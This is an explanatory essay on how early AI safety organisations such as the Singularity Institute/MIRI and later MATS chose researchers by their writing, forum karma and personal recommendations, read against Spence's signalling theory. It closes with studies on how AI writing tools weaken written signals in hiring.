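# Hiring by writing and reputation in AI safety, from the Singularity Institute to today's mentorship programs

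## Why a new field hired people without the usual qualifications

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Alignment is the part of it about getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Large AI companies and universities now employ researchers on both, but the field began outside universities around 2000, in one small American non-profit and on the mailing lists and forums around it. The first organisations often chose people for their online writing, their standing in a small community, or a recommendation from someone already inside.

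Most employers would find this way of hiring odd and risky. What employers get from a candidate's degree helps explain why anyone did it.

### What a degree tells an employer

*Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence 1981), a survey of economic models of hiring, starts from the premise that people differ in ability and that employers cannot see the differences when they hire, or even for some time afterwards. Employers therefore rely on what economists call signals, which are observable facts they use to estimate abilities they cannot observe. A software firm, for example, might use an applicant's published code as a signal of how well they will program next year.

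A credential is one sort of signal. It is a qualification, such as a degree, that a recognised body issues and a stranger can check. *Credential Resources*, a US Department of Labor guide for the American job-training system, defines the issuer as a third party "with the relevant authority or expertise". *What is a Credential* (2018), a briefing from ACTE, an American association for career education, says employers value credentials because they then need not assess every applicant themselves. Credentials are also easy to check. A hospital can confirm a cardiologist's degree by ringing the medical school, and the person who calls doesn't need to know anything about hearts.

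Why a degree should carry any information is less obvious. Spence's answer is that schooling costs some people more than others. Take two kinds of worker, one worth 50 to an employer and the other worth 90 (the numbers are made up, the logic is Spence's), and suppose that schooling teaches neither of them anything useful. A year of it costs the weaker worker 20, in money and misery, and the stronger one 10. Employers pay 90 to anyone with three years of schooling and 50 to everyone else. The weaker worker would have to spend 60 to gain 40, and stays away. The stronger one spends 30 to gain 40, and enrols. The employers' guess comes true, and it would come true for any requirement between two and four years. In general, with productivities f₁ < f₂ and yearly costs c₁ > c₂, the required schooling e* has to satisfy

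(f₂ − f₁)/c₁ < e* < (f₂ − f₁)/c₂.

Hardly anyone thinks that schooling teaches nothing. When the economist Kenneth Arrow set out the same extreme case in 1973, treating higher education purely as a "screening device", he immediately added that professional schools and science courses do teach skills the market wants (extracts in Econlib's *What Arrow Said*, 2012). Spence thought that both effects were probably at work, and that they are hard to tell apart in the data an economist can expect to have. The distinction makes little difference to an employer, since graduates are better on average either way.

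The source of that average does matter. In Spence's model, employers know exactly how productive people at each level of schooling turn out to be, and Arrow imagined a buyer of labour with "very good statistical information but nothing more". A large hospital or bank can have statistics close to this because it has hired many graduates. An organisation with a handful of staff, in a field where hardly anyone has worked, has no average to use.

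Some very able people also lose out in Spence's model. They find schooling expensive, sometimes for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a poor family, and may get much less of it than they should. Spence found this worrying and remarked that the market would work better with some mechanism for identifying them. This is a fair economic argument for looking past degrees, though it leaves the mechanism open.

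### No degree to ask for

In the 2000s an organisation working on the risks of advanced AI could not require a degree in the subject, because none existed. A degree needs teachers and some agreement about what graduates should know. Timelines' online chronology, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, records that in 2007 the Singularity Institute, the non-profit at the centre of the field, rewrote its mission to include fostering "the creation of a research community", which suggests that it did not think it had one yet. The chronology also records that the standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first mentioned "Friendly AI" (the institute's name for AI that would be safe for humanity) in its third edition, in December 2009. As late as 2021 the team that runs the field's main research forum still called the field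 "pre-paradigmatic" in an FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, meaning roughly that researchers had not settled on shared basic questions and methods.

A doctorate in a related field, such as computer science, was good evidence of skill in that field but weaker evidence that someone could reason well about machines nobody had built. It was no evidence that they would hold back a dangerous result when publishing it would help their career.

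Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of college probably played a part too. Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders and its best-known writer, never attended college. In Horgan's interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky sided with economists who regard college as mostly a "positional good", meaning something worth having largely because other people have less of it. With Yudkowsky at its centre, the institute was unlikely to reject people for lacking a degree.

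Employers were left with informal credentials, meaning anything other than a formal qualification that makes them take a candidate seriously, such as a body of posts, a good reputation on a forum or an insider's recommendation. For example, a non-profit might interview someone because its researchers have enjoyed that person's essays for a year.

Hiring this way is obviously less legible, meaning that people outside the group can't as easily see and check why the group judged a person able. A director can explain hiring a Stanford PhD to a donor in one line, but has to ask the donor to read forty posts on decision theory to explain hiring the person who wrote them.

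### The institute, the forums and the fellowship

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Its first stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It later moved towards research on how anyone could do so safely, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had just bought the institute's annual conference, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion. It also said that the new name suited its turn towards technical research.

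The first email on the SL4 mailing list went out on 6 February 2000, a few months before the institute was founded. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about future technology. One early participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list split off from an older one called "extropians" and that its main subject was artificial general intelligence, or AI as broadly capable as a person. Announcing an online chat for members in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderators and a preference for advanced topics.

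LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning well. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009, seeding it with posts he had written for *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog he had shared with the economist Robin Hanson since 2006. Finding researchers was one of the aims from early on. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had grown frustrated with the quality of thinking on SL4 and turned to teaching the skills that AI safety research needed, hoping to create a culture that would keep finding and training new researchers. This seems to have worked quickly. In its review of 2009, the institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI being the institute's initials) and reported that many participants in its visiting fellows programme had first discovered it there. According to a short history on the Effective Altruism Forum, activity on the site had fallen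 to a fraction of its earlier level by 2015, and a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017.

The same team opened the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018 for technical research on alignment. It replaced a smaller forum that MIRI had run for two years. Habryka, then LessWrong's lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that it was meant to give established researchers room for specialist discussion while still letting newcomers learn and prove themselves. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment.

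MATS is the youngest of the five, and the only one that mainly trains people. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started it as a trial in late 2021, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as its only mentor, to help people get from a reading group to a job. MATS then stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" (ML is machine learning). By its own count, it has since supported over 500 researchers with more than 100 mentors. It is now a 12-week paid fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London, that places new researchers with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its selection process has grown to include references, standardised tests and a review by the mentors. In its call for the winter of 2027, MATS said it looks for talent "that traditional pipelines might overlook", which is close to the mechanism Spence wished for.

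A completed fellowship falls somewhere between a formal and an informal credential. It isn't a degree, but the Department of Labor counts a credential as industry-recognised if companies in a sector seek or accept it when they hire. If AI safety employers start asking for MATS by name, it will be hard to keep calling that fellowship an informal credential.

### Posts, karma and a good word

People tend to use the word "reputation" for three informal credentials. Each comes from a different source, and some are easier to check than others.

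A written record is the body of posts, comments and papers that a person has published. The writer needs nobody's permission to publish it. In principle, anyone can inspect the reasoning, so an employer who distrusts everybody else's opinion can form their own. In practice, that takes hours and a reader who knows the subject well enough to tell a good argument from one that is only well written. A donor or a journalist may not be able to tell the difference.

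Karma is the score a forum user builds up from other users' votes on their posts and comments. Much of its appeal is that anyone can check it in a second, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did. A high score may mean that experts found the work sound or that many people enjoyed it. Habryka's design for the Alignment Forum partly separated the two by giving each user a second score specific to the forum's members, alongside a general score that combines both sites. A stranger can then see whether the specialists agreed with the wider group of users, though not their reasons.

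Vouching is a personal endorsement of a candidate by one named person the employer already trusts. It is often given in private, and usually only the employer can inspect it. Even the candidate may not know what the referee wrote. For its 2021 trial, SERI first asked the mentors of an introductory AI safety course which participants were promising, then interviewed the people they named. Outsiders could not have checked those recommendations, but a mentor who has watched someone think for weeks may know things that no post would reveal.

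The Alignment Forum's route to membership shows why people confuse writing, karma scores and endorsements. A newcomer writes posts on LessWrong. Members who like a post can promote it to the Alignment Forum, which is a kind of public endorsement, and their votes add to the writer's second karma score. Once a writer has earned frequent promotions and a good deal of karma from members, the system automatically recommends them to the moderators as a possible member. Because the posts, score and endorsements accumulate together, an outsider who sees only the membership cannot tell which of them led to it.

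The same arrangement is a mild case of gatekeeping, in which a few people or institutions control who may enter a field. If a laboratory interviews only people recommended by one of six senior researchers, those six are gatekeepers, whether or not they want to be. The Alignment Forum had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, and its FAQ said the group would not grow quickly. Several existing members had to be excited by a person's work before that person could join, and working on alignment for a living was not enough. Outsiders could still write on LessWrong or submit a post for review, so the members controlled a platform rather than the whole field. The forum's team does not control how far employers treat membership as a mark of quality.

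Universities are gatekeepers too, and much bigger ones. But a university that hands out worthless degrees may lose its accreditation, and in the United States its students may then lose federal financial aid. This is a form of accountability, which means that someone must explain a decision and faces consequences if it was bad. A manager who hires on a friend's recommendation is also accountable if he or she must justify a failed project to the board, but this accountability doesn't extend to the forum users whose votes brought the candidate to the manager's notice.

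An employer without degrees to go by can test applicants itself instead of relying on informal credentials. In awarding Spence a share of that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) distinguished signalling, in which the better-informed side spends money or effort to show its quality, from screening, in which the less-informed side finds ways to draw the information out. An applicant who writes forty good posts is signalling, while an employer who gives every applicant the same test, or pays them for a few weeks of trial work, is screening.

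Some people would judge candidates who lack the usual qualifications mainly by their writing, some by achievements that outsiders recognise, some by the word of a trusted colleague, and some by structured tests and trials. They disagree about which signals predict good work, who gets in, and who is responsible for a bad choice.

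## How the Singularity Institute and MIRI chose people, 2003 to 2019

All four camps argue from the same history, much of which is on record because the people involved blogged about nearly everything they did.

### A page for would-be programmers

In 2003 Yudkowsky published a web page, *So you want to be a seed AI programmer*, for people who hoped to help the Singularity Institute build its AI. A seed AI is a program that starts out fairly simple and then keeps improving itself. The passages that the blogger Jeff Kaufman quoted in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) show roughly whom the institute wanted before LessWrong existed.

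Yudkowsky expected some of the work to be ordinary programming, separate from the deep questions about AI. He thought any "decent True Hacker", meaning a gifted programmer, could do it. But there might be only a few such positions for "nongeniuses", and he expected tight competition for them. Applicants needed programming ability, experience and a habit of steady output, and some knowledge of cognitive science would help.

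He was sarcastic about degrees. "I am tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful," he wrote, before adding that he wouldn't hold anyone's "reckless youth" against them. The joke only works if the writer thinks academic AI research was teaching people the wrong things.

He also admitted that he had written much of the page to scare people away. He said the people the institute would end up hiring "didn't need to read this whole page", because a hint would have been enough for them. This approach leaves most of the sorting to the applicants and favors people who don't doubt themselves, who are not necessarily more able.

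By 2017 at least one outside researcher held the page against Yudkowsky. Kaufman wrote to ask Yudkowsky whether he was more like a scientist who wouldn't now say what an old paper said, because science had moved on, or like one retracting the paper. Yudkowsky, who was 24 when he wrote the page, skimmed it and answered that his position was closer to the first.

He had clearly changed his view of how much programming mattered. The 2003 page listed Java as the likely programming language. When LessWrong users teased him about this some years later, he explained the choice and added that AI "is not a coding problem". If he was right, True Hackers were the wrong people to look for. By 2012 the institute was looking for mathematicians instead.

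### Fifteen people in a house

The institute first advertised on LessWrong in the spring of 2009, when the site was a month or two old. The site had temporarily banned discussion of AI, so the advertisement needed an exemption. It invited people to spend the summer near San Francisco working on the institute's projects. Anna Salamon, who worked for the institute, would read applicants' emails first. Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. Promising young people would get special consideration, but the institute mostly wanted older people with "actual past success".

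Fifteen LessWrong users spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara. In December, Salamon (2009) invited more people in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, this time on a rolling basis. The requirements were much the same as before, but Salamon also listed many optional extras, including dazzling brilliance at maths or philosophy, a record of academic papers, experience managing people in a large organisation, extraversion, web design and a legal background. She also wanted "cognitive diversity", by which she meant any difference from the typical LessWrong user that might help someone notice what the others were missing.

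Applicants had to send one email explaining why they were interested, what skills they had and what evidence they had for those skills. They could also attach a CV. The institute paid for room and board, and for flights where necessary, but gave no other stipend.

Salamon's reasoning was the opposite of the 2003 page's. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had failed to get in touch because they weren't sure they were good enough. She asked such people to write anyway and let the institute turn them down. The institute would lose far more by missing a capable applicant than by reading one more email.

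Taking an unsuitable fellow also cost little. An organiser told readers that a fellow cost about $1,000 a month, including flights, so three months with the wrong person would cost around $3,000 and take up a bed and some of the staff's attention. A bad salaried hire would have cost many times more. It therefore made sense to accept some applicants who might prove unsuitable, although space was limited. One reader asked whether a borderline applicant could improve their chances by paying their own way, and the organiser replied that it might help but guaranteed nothing.

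By the summer of 2010, the fellowship lasted from a week to three months. In comments on that year's call, people announced that they had applied, in words such as "email sent", and other users gave them karma for it. One user thought this was the forum's way of encouraging shy people. The custom was kind, but karma earned this way is weak evidence about the applicants.

Mike Blume, a fellow since the first summer, shows how someone could get from the forum to the house. Kaj Sotala interviewed him in *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Blume had been working on a doctorate in experimental particle physics at Santa Barbara. He found Reddit through a web comic, and Yudkowsky's posts on *Overcoming Bias* through Reddit. When LessWrong opened, he began posting there, mostly questions, and became what he called "a fairly highly ranked author". Then Salamon passed through Santa Barbara and proposed a meetup.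 The next day she talked with him about existential risk, and he asked his department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara.

Karma clearly played some part in this. But before Blume joined the programme, the last step was a long conversation with the person who ran admissions. He also already had a physics degree and a place on a doctoral programme. His writing seems to have helped mainly by bringing him into the community where such conversations happened.

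No one could have guessed from his forum ranking what he did next. He helped two other people with a paper and did some mathematical modelling for it, but concluded that he shouldn't specialise in writing papers because others in the house were much more productive at it. He was good with computers, so he set up a private copy of LessWrong for internal discussions and a network for people working elsewhere. By the time of the interview, he was learning to build websites at a friend's startup. He hoped to find a software job that would pay the living costs of two or three interns.

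Another fellow, in *sing faq*, described a month at what he called a "startup think-tank". He taught someone to program in C, worked on a grant application, proofread, and helped prepare the institute's annual conference. He also drafted a paper applying Goodhart's law to AI. The law, from economics, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. For example, a school's exam results become a worse measure of its teaching once the head teacher's pay depends on them.

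Selection at the house was therefore loose, and much of the sorting happened after people arrived. It also didn't depend on Yudkowsky. A fellow who stayed for two weeks reported that Yudkowsky had nothing to do with the programme and probably didn't know the fellow was there.

### Points for karma

The institute did at some stage track how people performed. After Holden Karnofsky criticised the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012, people who knew it from the inside began arguing in the comments about what the fellowship had been for. One remembered it as a way of sorting people into useful roles, including as replacements for the existing managers. Another had never heard of this purpose and doubted that anyone had it in mind at the time.

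The second commenter cited an internal points system for scoring the fellows, and recalled that fellows got no points for spotting and fixing the organisation's problems, or for administrative work other than cleaning the house or giving people lifts. "It was all about getting karma on LW or writing conference papers," the commenter wrote. They had once offered to help with the organisation directly, and were told that someone so competent should do something more useful, like starting another business.

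This is one person's recollection, written about two years later in the middle of an argument. The system certainly existed, because Kaj Sotala mentioned it in the diary in the spring of 2010 and called it a recent development. Blume, who hadn't used it himself, described it more warmly, saying it let people choose their own projects while giving them an idea of which ones were most valuable. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a list of what different kinds of work are worth both guides people and grades them.

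The karma point system began almost a year after the first fellows arrived, so it can't have governed that first summer. It scored people for what they did once they were in the house. Nobody has described karma as an entry requirement or explained what the institute did with the totals.

Still, if the commenter's memory is right, the institute was awarding points for the same writing that was supposed to show who was good. The two-week visitor wrote a LessWrong post during the stay and said one benefit of being there was that people treated such writing as a worthwhile use of time. That encouragement was probably pleasant and may well have led to better posts, but it also meant that a fellow's karma partly reflected living in a house full of encouraging LessWrong users, which is more or less the problem in the Goodhart paper.

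In 2011 the institute tried a more organised format. Many fellows had been free to do whatever they wanted, which some, including Sotala, found difficult at first. *Rationality Boot Camp* announced ten weeks of planned activities for that summer to teach mental skills. Participants would practise betting at the right odds, meditate, and build social courage by making requests they knew people would refuse. One of the teachers was a new arrival who was running the institute by the end of the year.

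### From blogger to director in nine months

Luke Muehlhauser worked in IT in Los Angeles and wrote a blog called *Common Sense Atheism*. Arguments about self-improving machines convinced him that little else was worth working on, and he started preparing a paper and a book about Friendly AI. In a LessWrong discussion, he said he researched by downloading every paper he could find on about ten keywords, skimming them all, listing the ones that mattered and reading those properly. He had savings to live on for a while, but not for long. When another user suggested the Visiting Fellows programme, Muehlhauser replied that he already had a place and had quit his job because of it.

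Muehlhauser was just the sort of applicant Salamon had worried about, and he almost didn't apply. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said he had assumed he wasn't special enough even for an unpaid fellowship, until Louie Helm, a volunteer at the institute, called him on Skype and persuaded him to send the email.

In March 2011, before he had any position at the institute, he published a LessWrong post explaining in detail how it could get its work into mainstream journals. In April he moved to the San Francisco area as an unpaid fellow and intern. One of his first projects was the institute's first strategic plan. He spent more than a hundred hours on it, talking to everyone who worked there, and the board approved it. He also helped organise a one-week rationality course, taught at the boot camp and published a website for academics about the institute's ideas.

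That August the institute asked LessWrong readers to help pay his salary. In its appeal, it suggested that anyone who had followed the site for the past few months had probably already thought the institute should hire him. It invited donors to write "Yay for Luke!" on their cheques, and other donors had promised to match whatever came in by the end of the month. Few employers let a candidate's blog readers contribute directly to his salary. The appeal was a more demanding test of his reputation than karma because readers had to give money rather than just vote. But they were still judging his writing, and perhaps his popularity, since they had not seen him run anything.

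He became a research fellow in September 2011 and executive director in November, by his own count within nine months of first contacting the institute. He later told the same forum that he had no management experience at the time and had felt uneasy about taking the job. When he faced a problem, he read what experts said about it, asked people who had solved it before, and did what they advised.

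Muehlhauser's writing explains how he got into the institute better than it explains why he became director. His posts showed that he read widely and explained things clearly, but they were little evidence that he could run an office. By November his colleagues had seen about seven months of his work, including a planning exercise for which he talked to the whole staff. Those months were in effect a long trial for the directorship, though nobody had planned them as one. Looking back in 2012, Yudkowsky was grateful that the institute had been able to afford "risks like paying Luke to stay on for a while", well before anyone knew he would be director.

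A LessWrong user asked whether it would look bad to have a recent intern in charge. Muehlhauser didn't think so, and answered that the institute was not a place where you had to "pay your dues". Its leaders would give responsibility to anyone who worked hard, was competent and got along with people, provided they were clearly committed to rationality and to reducing existential risk. He also told potential researchers that they didn't need a PhD, and that he didn't care whether they worked at Princeton or at a community college. Although a stranger could check hard work from its results, only people already inside could judge someone's commitment and how well they got along with the others.

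Two more people joined the staff when Muehlhauser became a researcher. Helm became director of development after volunteering for even longer than Muehlhauser had. Carl Shulman became a researcher after doing a lot of volunteer work and writing papers on subjects such as arms control and advanced AI. All three had first worked for the institute unpaid, so it already knew their work when it hired them. This route was open only to people who could work for months without pay.

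### Fourteen dollars an hour

The Singularity Institute also offered paid work to people it had never met. Muehlhauser had moved much of its work to remote collaborators, and he told donors in 2012 that he had a dozen papers in progress. He would direct the research and write the final drafts, and helpers would put in 80 to 95 per cent of the hours.

In 2011 and 2012, the Singularity Institute advertised on LessWrong for researchers to find and summarise literature and editors to polish second drafts. Pay started at $14 an hour for at least 20 hours a week, at any time of day. One reader who planned to apply was earning about the same by tutoring calculus online. Researchers recorded their own hours, but they worked in shared documents, so someone who claimed two hours and had changed nothing would probably be questioned.

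The advert for editors read, "Age and credentials are irrelevant; only the product matters." Applicants received an example of good editing and an unedited article to comment on, unpaid, and Muehlhauser would hire anyone whose comments were good enough. This is screening in its simplest form, and it suits editing because the test is a sample of the job itself. An employer who has seen someone edit one article well has a decent idea of how they will edit the next.

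The test for researchers was harder. The institute wanted to teach people better habits of thought, so it emailed earlier applicants and asked them to review what was known about changing habits. They had to summarise the most important findings, quote the key paragraphs and criticise badly designed studies. Muehlhauser later decided that the task took too long and had "screened off too many otherwise capable people". He introduced a shorter one and invited people he had already rejected to try again. The institute was still accepting applications in December 2012.

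Suppose the review took ten hours and one applicant in ten got a job (both numbers are invented). Each hire would then take a hundred hours of applicants' unpaid time, worth $1,400 at the advertised rate. Nearly all of those hours would come from people who got nothing for them, and the applicants with the best alternatives have the most reason to skip the test. So a demanding test can measure the people who take it quite accurately and still lose many of the people the employer wants.

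The institute's indifference to credentials had limits, too. In the same period it wanted someone to explain its main technical result, a theory of how an agent should make decisions, in a form that academic philosophers would accept. Comments are enough to judge an editor by, but a piece meant to persuade philosophers benefits from an author they already respect. The institute hired Rachael Briggs, a philosopher whose papers on decision theory had twice appeared in a yearly selection of the best work in the field, and Muehlhauser mentioned this record when he announced the arrangement.

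### The search for mathematicians

The institute's largest ambition in 2012 was to form a team that would build Friendly AI. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a plan posted on LessWrong that summer, called for people with the mathematical ability of medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. They also had to be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and committed enough to turn down Google or a hedge fund. Trustworthiness was required too, because a careless or disloyal member could release dangerous ideas. According to the plan, the number of such people on Earth might be close to zero.

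The institute would therefore have to train such people itself. Mathematical ability looked harder to change than the other qualities, so the institute planned to start with people who had it and teach them about AI risk and rationality. It would then concentrate on those who became deeply committed, choose the most trustworthy and determined among them, try them out for three months, and keep the best few.

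This procedure was more structured than anything in the fellowship, and its first step relied on a signal outsiders could check. Several LessWrong users disliked the signal. One was among only four people in their country ever to win a gold medal, but had not used mathematics significantly since university and doubted that the medal still predicted much. A science olympiad medallist pointed out that contests miss everyone who never entered, and that a medal may reflect good teachers or keen parents. Another user suggested judging people by their original research in mathematics. The reply was that young people rarely have any, and that when they do, it is hard to tell how much of it is their supervisor's.

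Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist and then an unpaid research associate at the institute, offered a limited defense of contests. He granted that most people with that level of ability have no medal and that some medallists lack the ability. But he thought contests produced far fewer false positives than almost any other outside indicator, at least until people have research careers to look at. This is compatible with most of the objections, since the critics were mostly worried about the able people whom contests miss.

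One user suspected that many people who had done well in the Putnam, the North American contest for undergraduates, attributed their results to luck and would never write to the institute. The user thought the institute might do better to gather everyone who was interested and judge them itself. Salamon had made nearly the same argument in 2009.

The people the institute most wanted kept turning it down. Muehlhauser admitted in May 2012 that his own papers mostly summarised and clarified other people's ideas, and that new insights in decision theory would have to come from someone else. He kept trying to hire such people, but two had refused in the previous three weeks. The institute made some defiant remarks about PhDs, and its openness to people without them was partly principled, but a small charity with an odd reputation also couldn't be choosy.

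### Five hundred hours and a two-day invitation

By 2013 the institute had become MIRI and was running research workshops, where invited guests spent several days on mathematical problems with its researchers. Nate Soares joined MIRI through these workshops. His account, *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, has encouraged many people to teach themselves the subject.

Soares had spent his teens and early twenties wanting to save the world without knowing how. About a year before he wrote the account, he read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Some months later, in the summer of 2013, he began donating to MIRI and studying mathematics. From 11 August to 12 December he studied seven textbooks, finishing five, and read some of MIRI's papers. He studied before work, at lunch and in the evening on weekdays, and for most of the day at weekends.

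He put the total at slightly under 500 hours over 18 weeks. He studied for 30 to 40 hours in a normal week and 5 to 15 a week in November, when he was also writing a novel for an annual challenge, and the midpoints of those ranges also give a total of about 500.

He read each chapter, did the exercises, and wrote out the difficult parts in his own words. When he got stuck, he asked for help on a mathematics website. Unusually, he also published reviews of the books, drafting each one on the Sunday after he finished, and wrote public summaries of two of MIRI's papers. He did this partly to make sure he wasn't glossing over anything. It also let anyone at MIRI see, week after week, what he had read and how well he had understood it, without having to set him a test.

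MIRI invited him to the first two days of its December workshop on logic, probability and reflection, and said he could stay longer if things went well. In the weeks before, he worried that he wouldn't know enough and would make a fool of himself. The workshop went well, and he helped Benja Fallenstein find a new result about "tiling agents", which are programs that design their own successors and need some mathematical guarantee that each successor will keep the same goals. About three weeks after the workshop, MIRI invited him to become a research associate.

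The reviews had made an invitation reasonable, and inviting him to the workshop for two days let MIRI's researchers find out whether he was good by working with him on a real problem. He had to produce mathematics in front of people who could tell whether it was right. If he turned out to be out of his depth, MIRI would lose very little and he would lose only a couple of days.

The associate's position was in effect a further trial. It was unpaid, and Soares kept his job and continued donating. A commenter explained to confused readers that an associate was a collaborator, not an employee, and expected that researchers would usually spend some time as associates before MIRI hired them. Soares became a full-time researcher on 1 April 2014, less than eight months after he opened the first textbook. Over the following year or so he wrote twelve papers, nine of them as main author, and put together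 MIRI's technical research agenda. He became executive director on 1 June 2015.

Soares already had a technical background, which people leave out when they tell this as the story of an outsider who got in on effort alone. He had bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics, had programmed professionally since 2008, and worked as a software engineer at Google. At school he had been two years ahead in mathematics and had won regional competitions, and he had studied some fairly abstract topics in his own time. He openly acknowledged all this, writing that he "certainly wasn't starting from a blank slate". He had no doctorate and little training in mathematical logic, but even a cautious employer with no interest in forums would have considered him a strong candidate for a technical job.

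He also remarked in passing that he had "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people", and that this had contributed to his success. He didn't say how much, and one career isn't enough to tell. His reviews, donations, contact with people at MIRI and mathematics were all evidence of that competence and drive. MIRI might never have heard of someone who studied just as hard and learned the same logic but published nothing.

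In October 2019, six years after Soares began studying, a LessWrong user asked whether it had become harder to become a MIRI mathematician than it was in 2013. By then MIRI had also been recruiting engineers for two years. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI staff member, described a hiring process that year in which MIRI got to know people over a longer period, with internships and trials before an offer. Soares had gone through an informal version of this process, spending two days at a workshop and then about three months as an unpaid associate before MIRI gave him a salary.

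## The case for judging people by what they write

Research in AI safety involves a lot of writing. Researchers set out problems, work through arguments and explain why other people's ideas fail. If a candidate has already done this in public, an employer can read the work instead of guessing its quality from a degree.

People who favour this approach also like its openness. Anyone can publish a post without a supervisor, an introduction or tuition fees, and anyone can criticise it in the comments. An employer who reads them can see how the author reacts when a stranger finds a mistake, which is hard to learn from a CV.

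Salamon's point about fellowship applications, that missing a capable person is far worse than reading one more email, applies to posts too. If reading a post properly takes half an hour and one unknown writer in a hundred is worth hiring (both numbers are invented), finding that person takes 50 hours, a little over a week's work, and they may stay for years.

Employers who look in unusual places also face less competition. One who insists on a doctorate from a famous university has to outbid every other employer who does. Research is also a decent field for taking chances on unknown people, because a bad paper mostly goes unread while a very good one can start a new line of work.

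*Stop Applying And Get To Work* gives job seekers similar advice, urging them to "figure out what needs doing and do it" without waiting for a fellowship or a job. Its author had spent about seven months, from March 2025, mostly sending applications, and found it discouraging. But the advice is only for people with "a sufficient financial safety net". Writing requires no tuition, but it takes time, and someone with two jobs or small children will struggle to find the nearly 500 hours that Soares put into his studies and reviews.

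The main objection is that most people can't judge technical writing. In one long LessWrong argument, a critic pointed out that readers take their medical problems to a doctor and not to a clever amateur. Working out from scratch whether someone reasons well is far harder than looking up their qualifications, and hardly anyone has time to do it often. The user on the other side agreed that credentials are a fair rule of thumb for people without the time or skill to check an argument, but thought that people who have both should simply read it and see whether it is right. Besides, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, two eminent AI researchers, flatly disagree about the danger of advanced AI, so superb credentials don't stop a person from being badly wrong about it. (The critic replied, fairly enough, that a quarrel among experts doesn't show that amateurs know better.)

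A good deal therefore depends on whether the employer has someone who can judge the argument as well as the prose.

### Why good posts were hard to fake

Even an employer who can't follow every step of an argument may learn something from a candidate's ability to write it. Spence's reasoning about schooling applies here too.

Suppose candidates would put in up to 200 hours of work to get a research job. A strong candidate can write a set of good technical posts in 100 hours. A weak one needs 300, because they have to learn the background first and keep throwing away flawed drafts. If employers hire people who have good posts, the strong candidate will write them. The weak one won't, because 300 hours is more than the job is worth to them, so anyone who has good posts is a strong candidate.

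If an AI system cuts the weak candidate's work to 80 hours, they come out 120 hours ahead. Both candidates therefore write, and the employer can no longer tell them apart by their posts.

The outcome can be worse if there is only one job and the employer picks between the two candidates at random. A set of posts then gives each of them half a chance of the job, and that chance is worth 100 hours. The strong candidate, who still writes by hand, only breaks even, while the weak one still gains 20 hours. The strong candidate, whom the employer wanted, may therefore be the first to give up on writing.

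But the example assumes that AI helps only the weak candidate. If the strong one also uses it and needs only 30 hours, the employer can ask for three times as many posts. These would take the strong candidate 90 hours and the weak one 240, so again only the strong one would find it worthwhile. Writing can still be a useful signal when AI makes it easier, as long as it remains much easier for able people.

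For *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. The researchers knew each writer's real background, so they could count the mistakes. Access to ChatGPT raised screening errors by the equivalent of 4 to 9 per cent. It made the pitches better but also more alike, because it helped weaker candidates slightly more than stronger ones. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged expertise more accurately. Without ChatGPT, evaluators may have been mistaking these writers' clumsy English for weak thinking.

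### What happened on a freelancing site

The best evidence from a real labour market comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely each proposal for a coding job was tailored to the advertisement. Before AI writing tools spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who put more effort into a proposal were also more likely to finish the job successfully. After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

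Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the older market and removed written signals from it entirely. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures are probably best read as the size of the damage if employers could learn nothing from writing.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers responded after April 2023, when the site gave some of its members a button that wrote tailored letters. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the button, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which, so people who still tailored their own letters got less credit for the effort.

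The employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews. The correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation scores may also fail to identify the best established workers, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about a worker explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

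Polished writing doesn't always sway recruiters. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get them more interviews. The improvement was mostly in the standard passages, which recruiters care less about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written without it.

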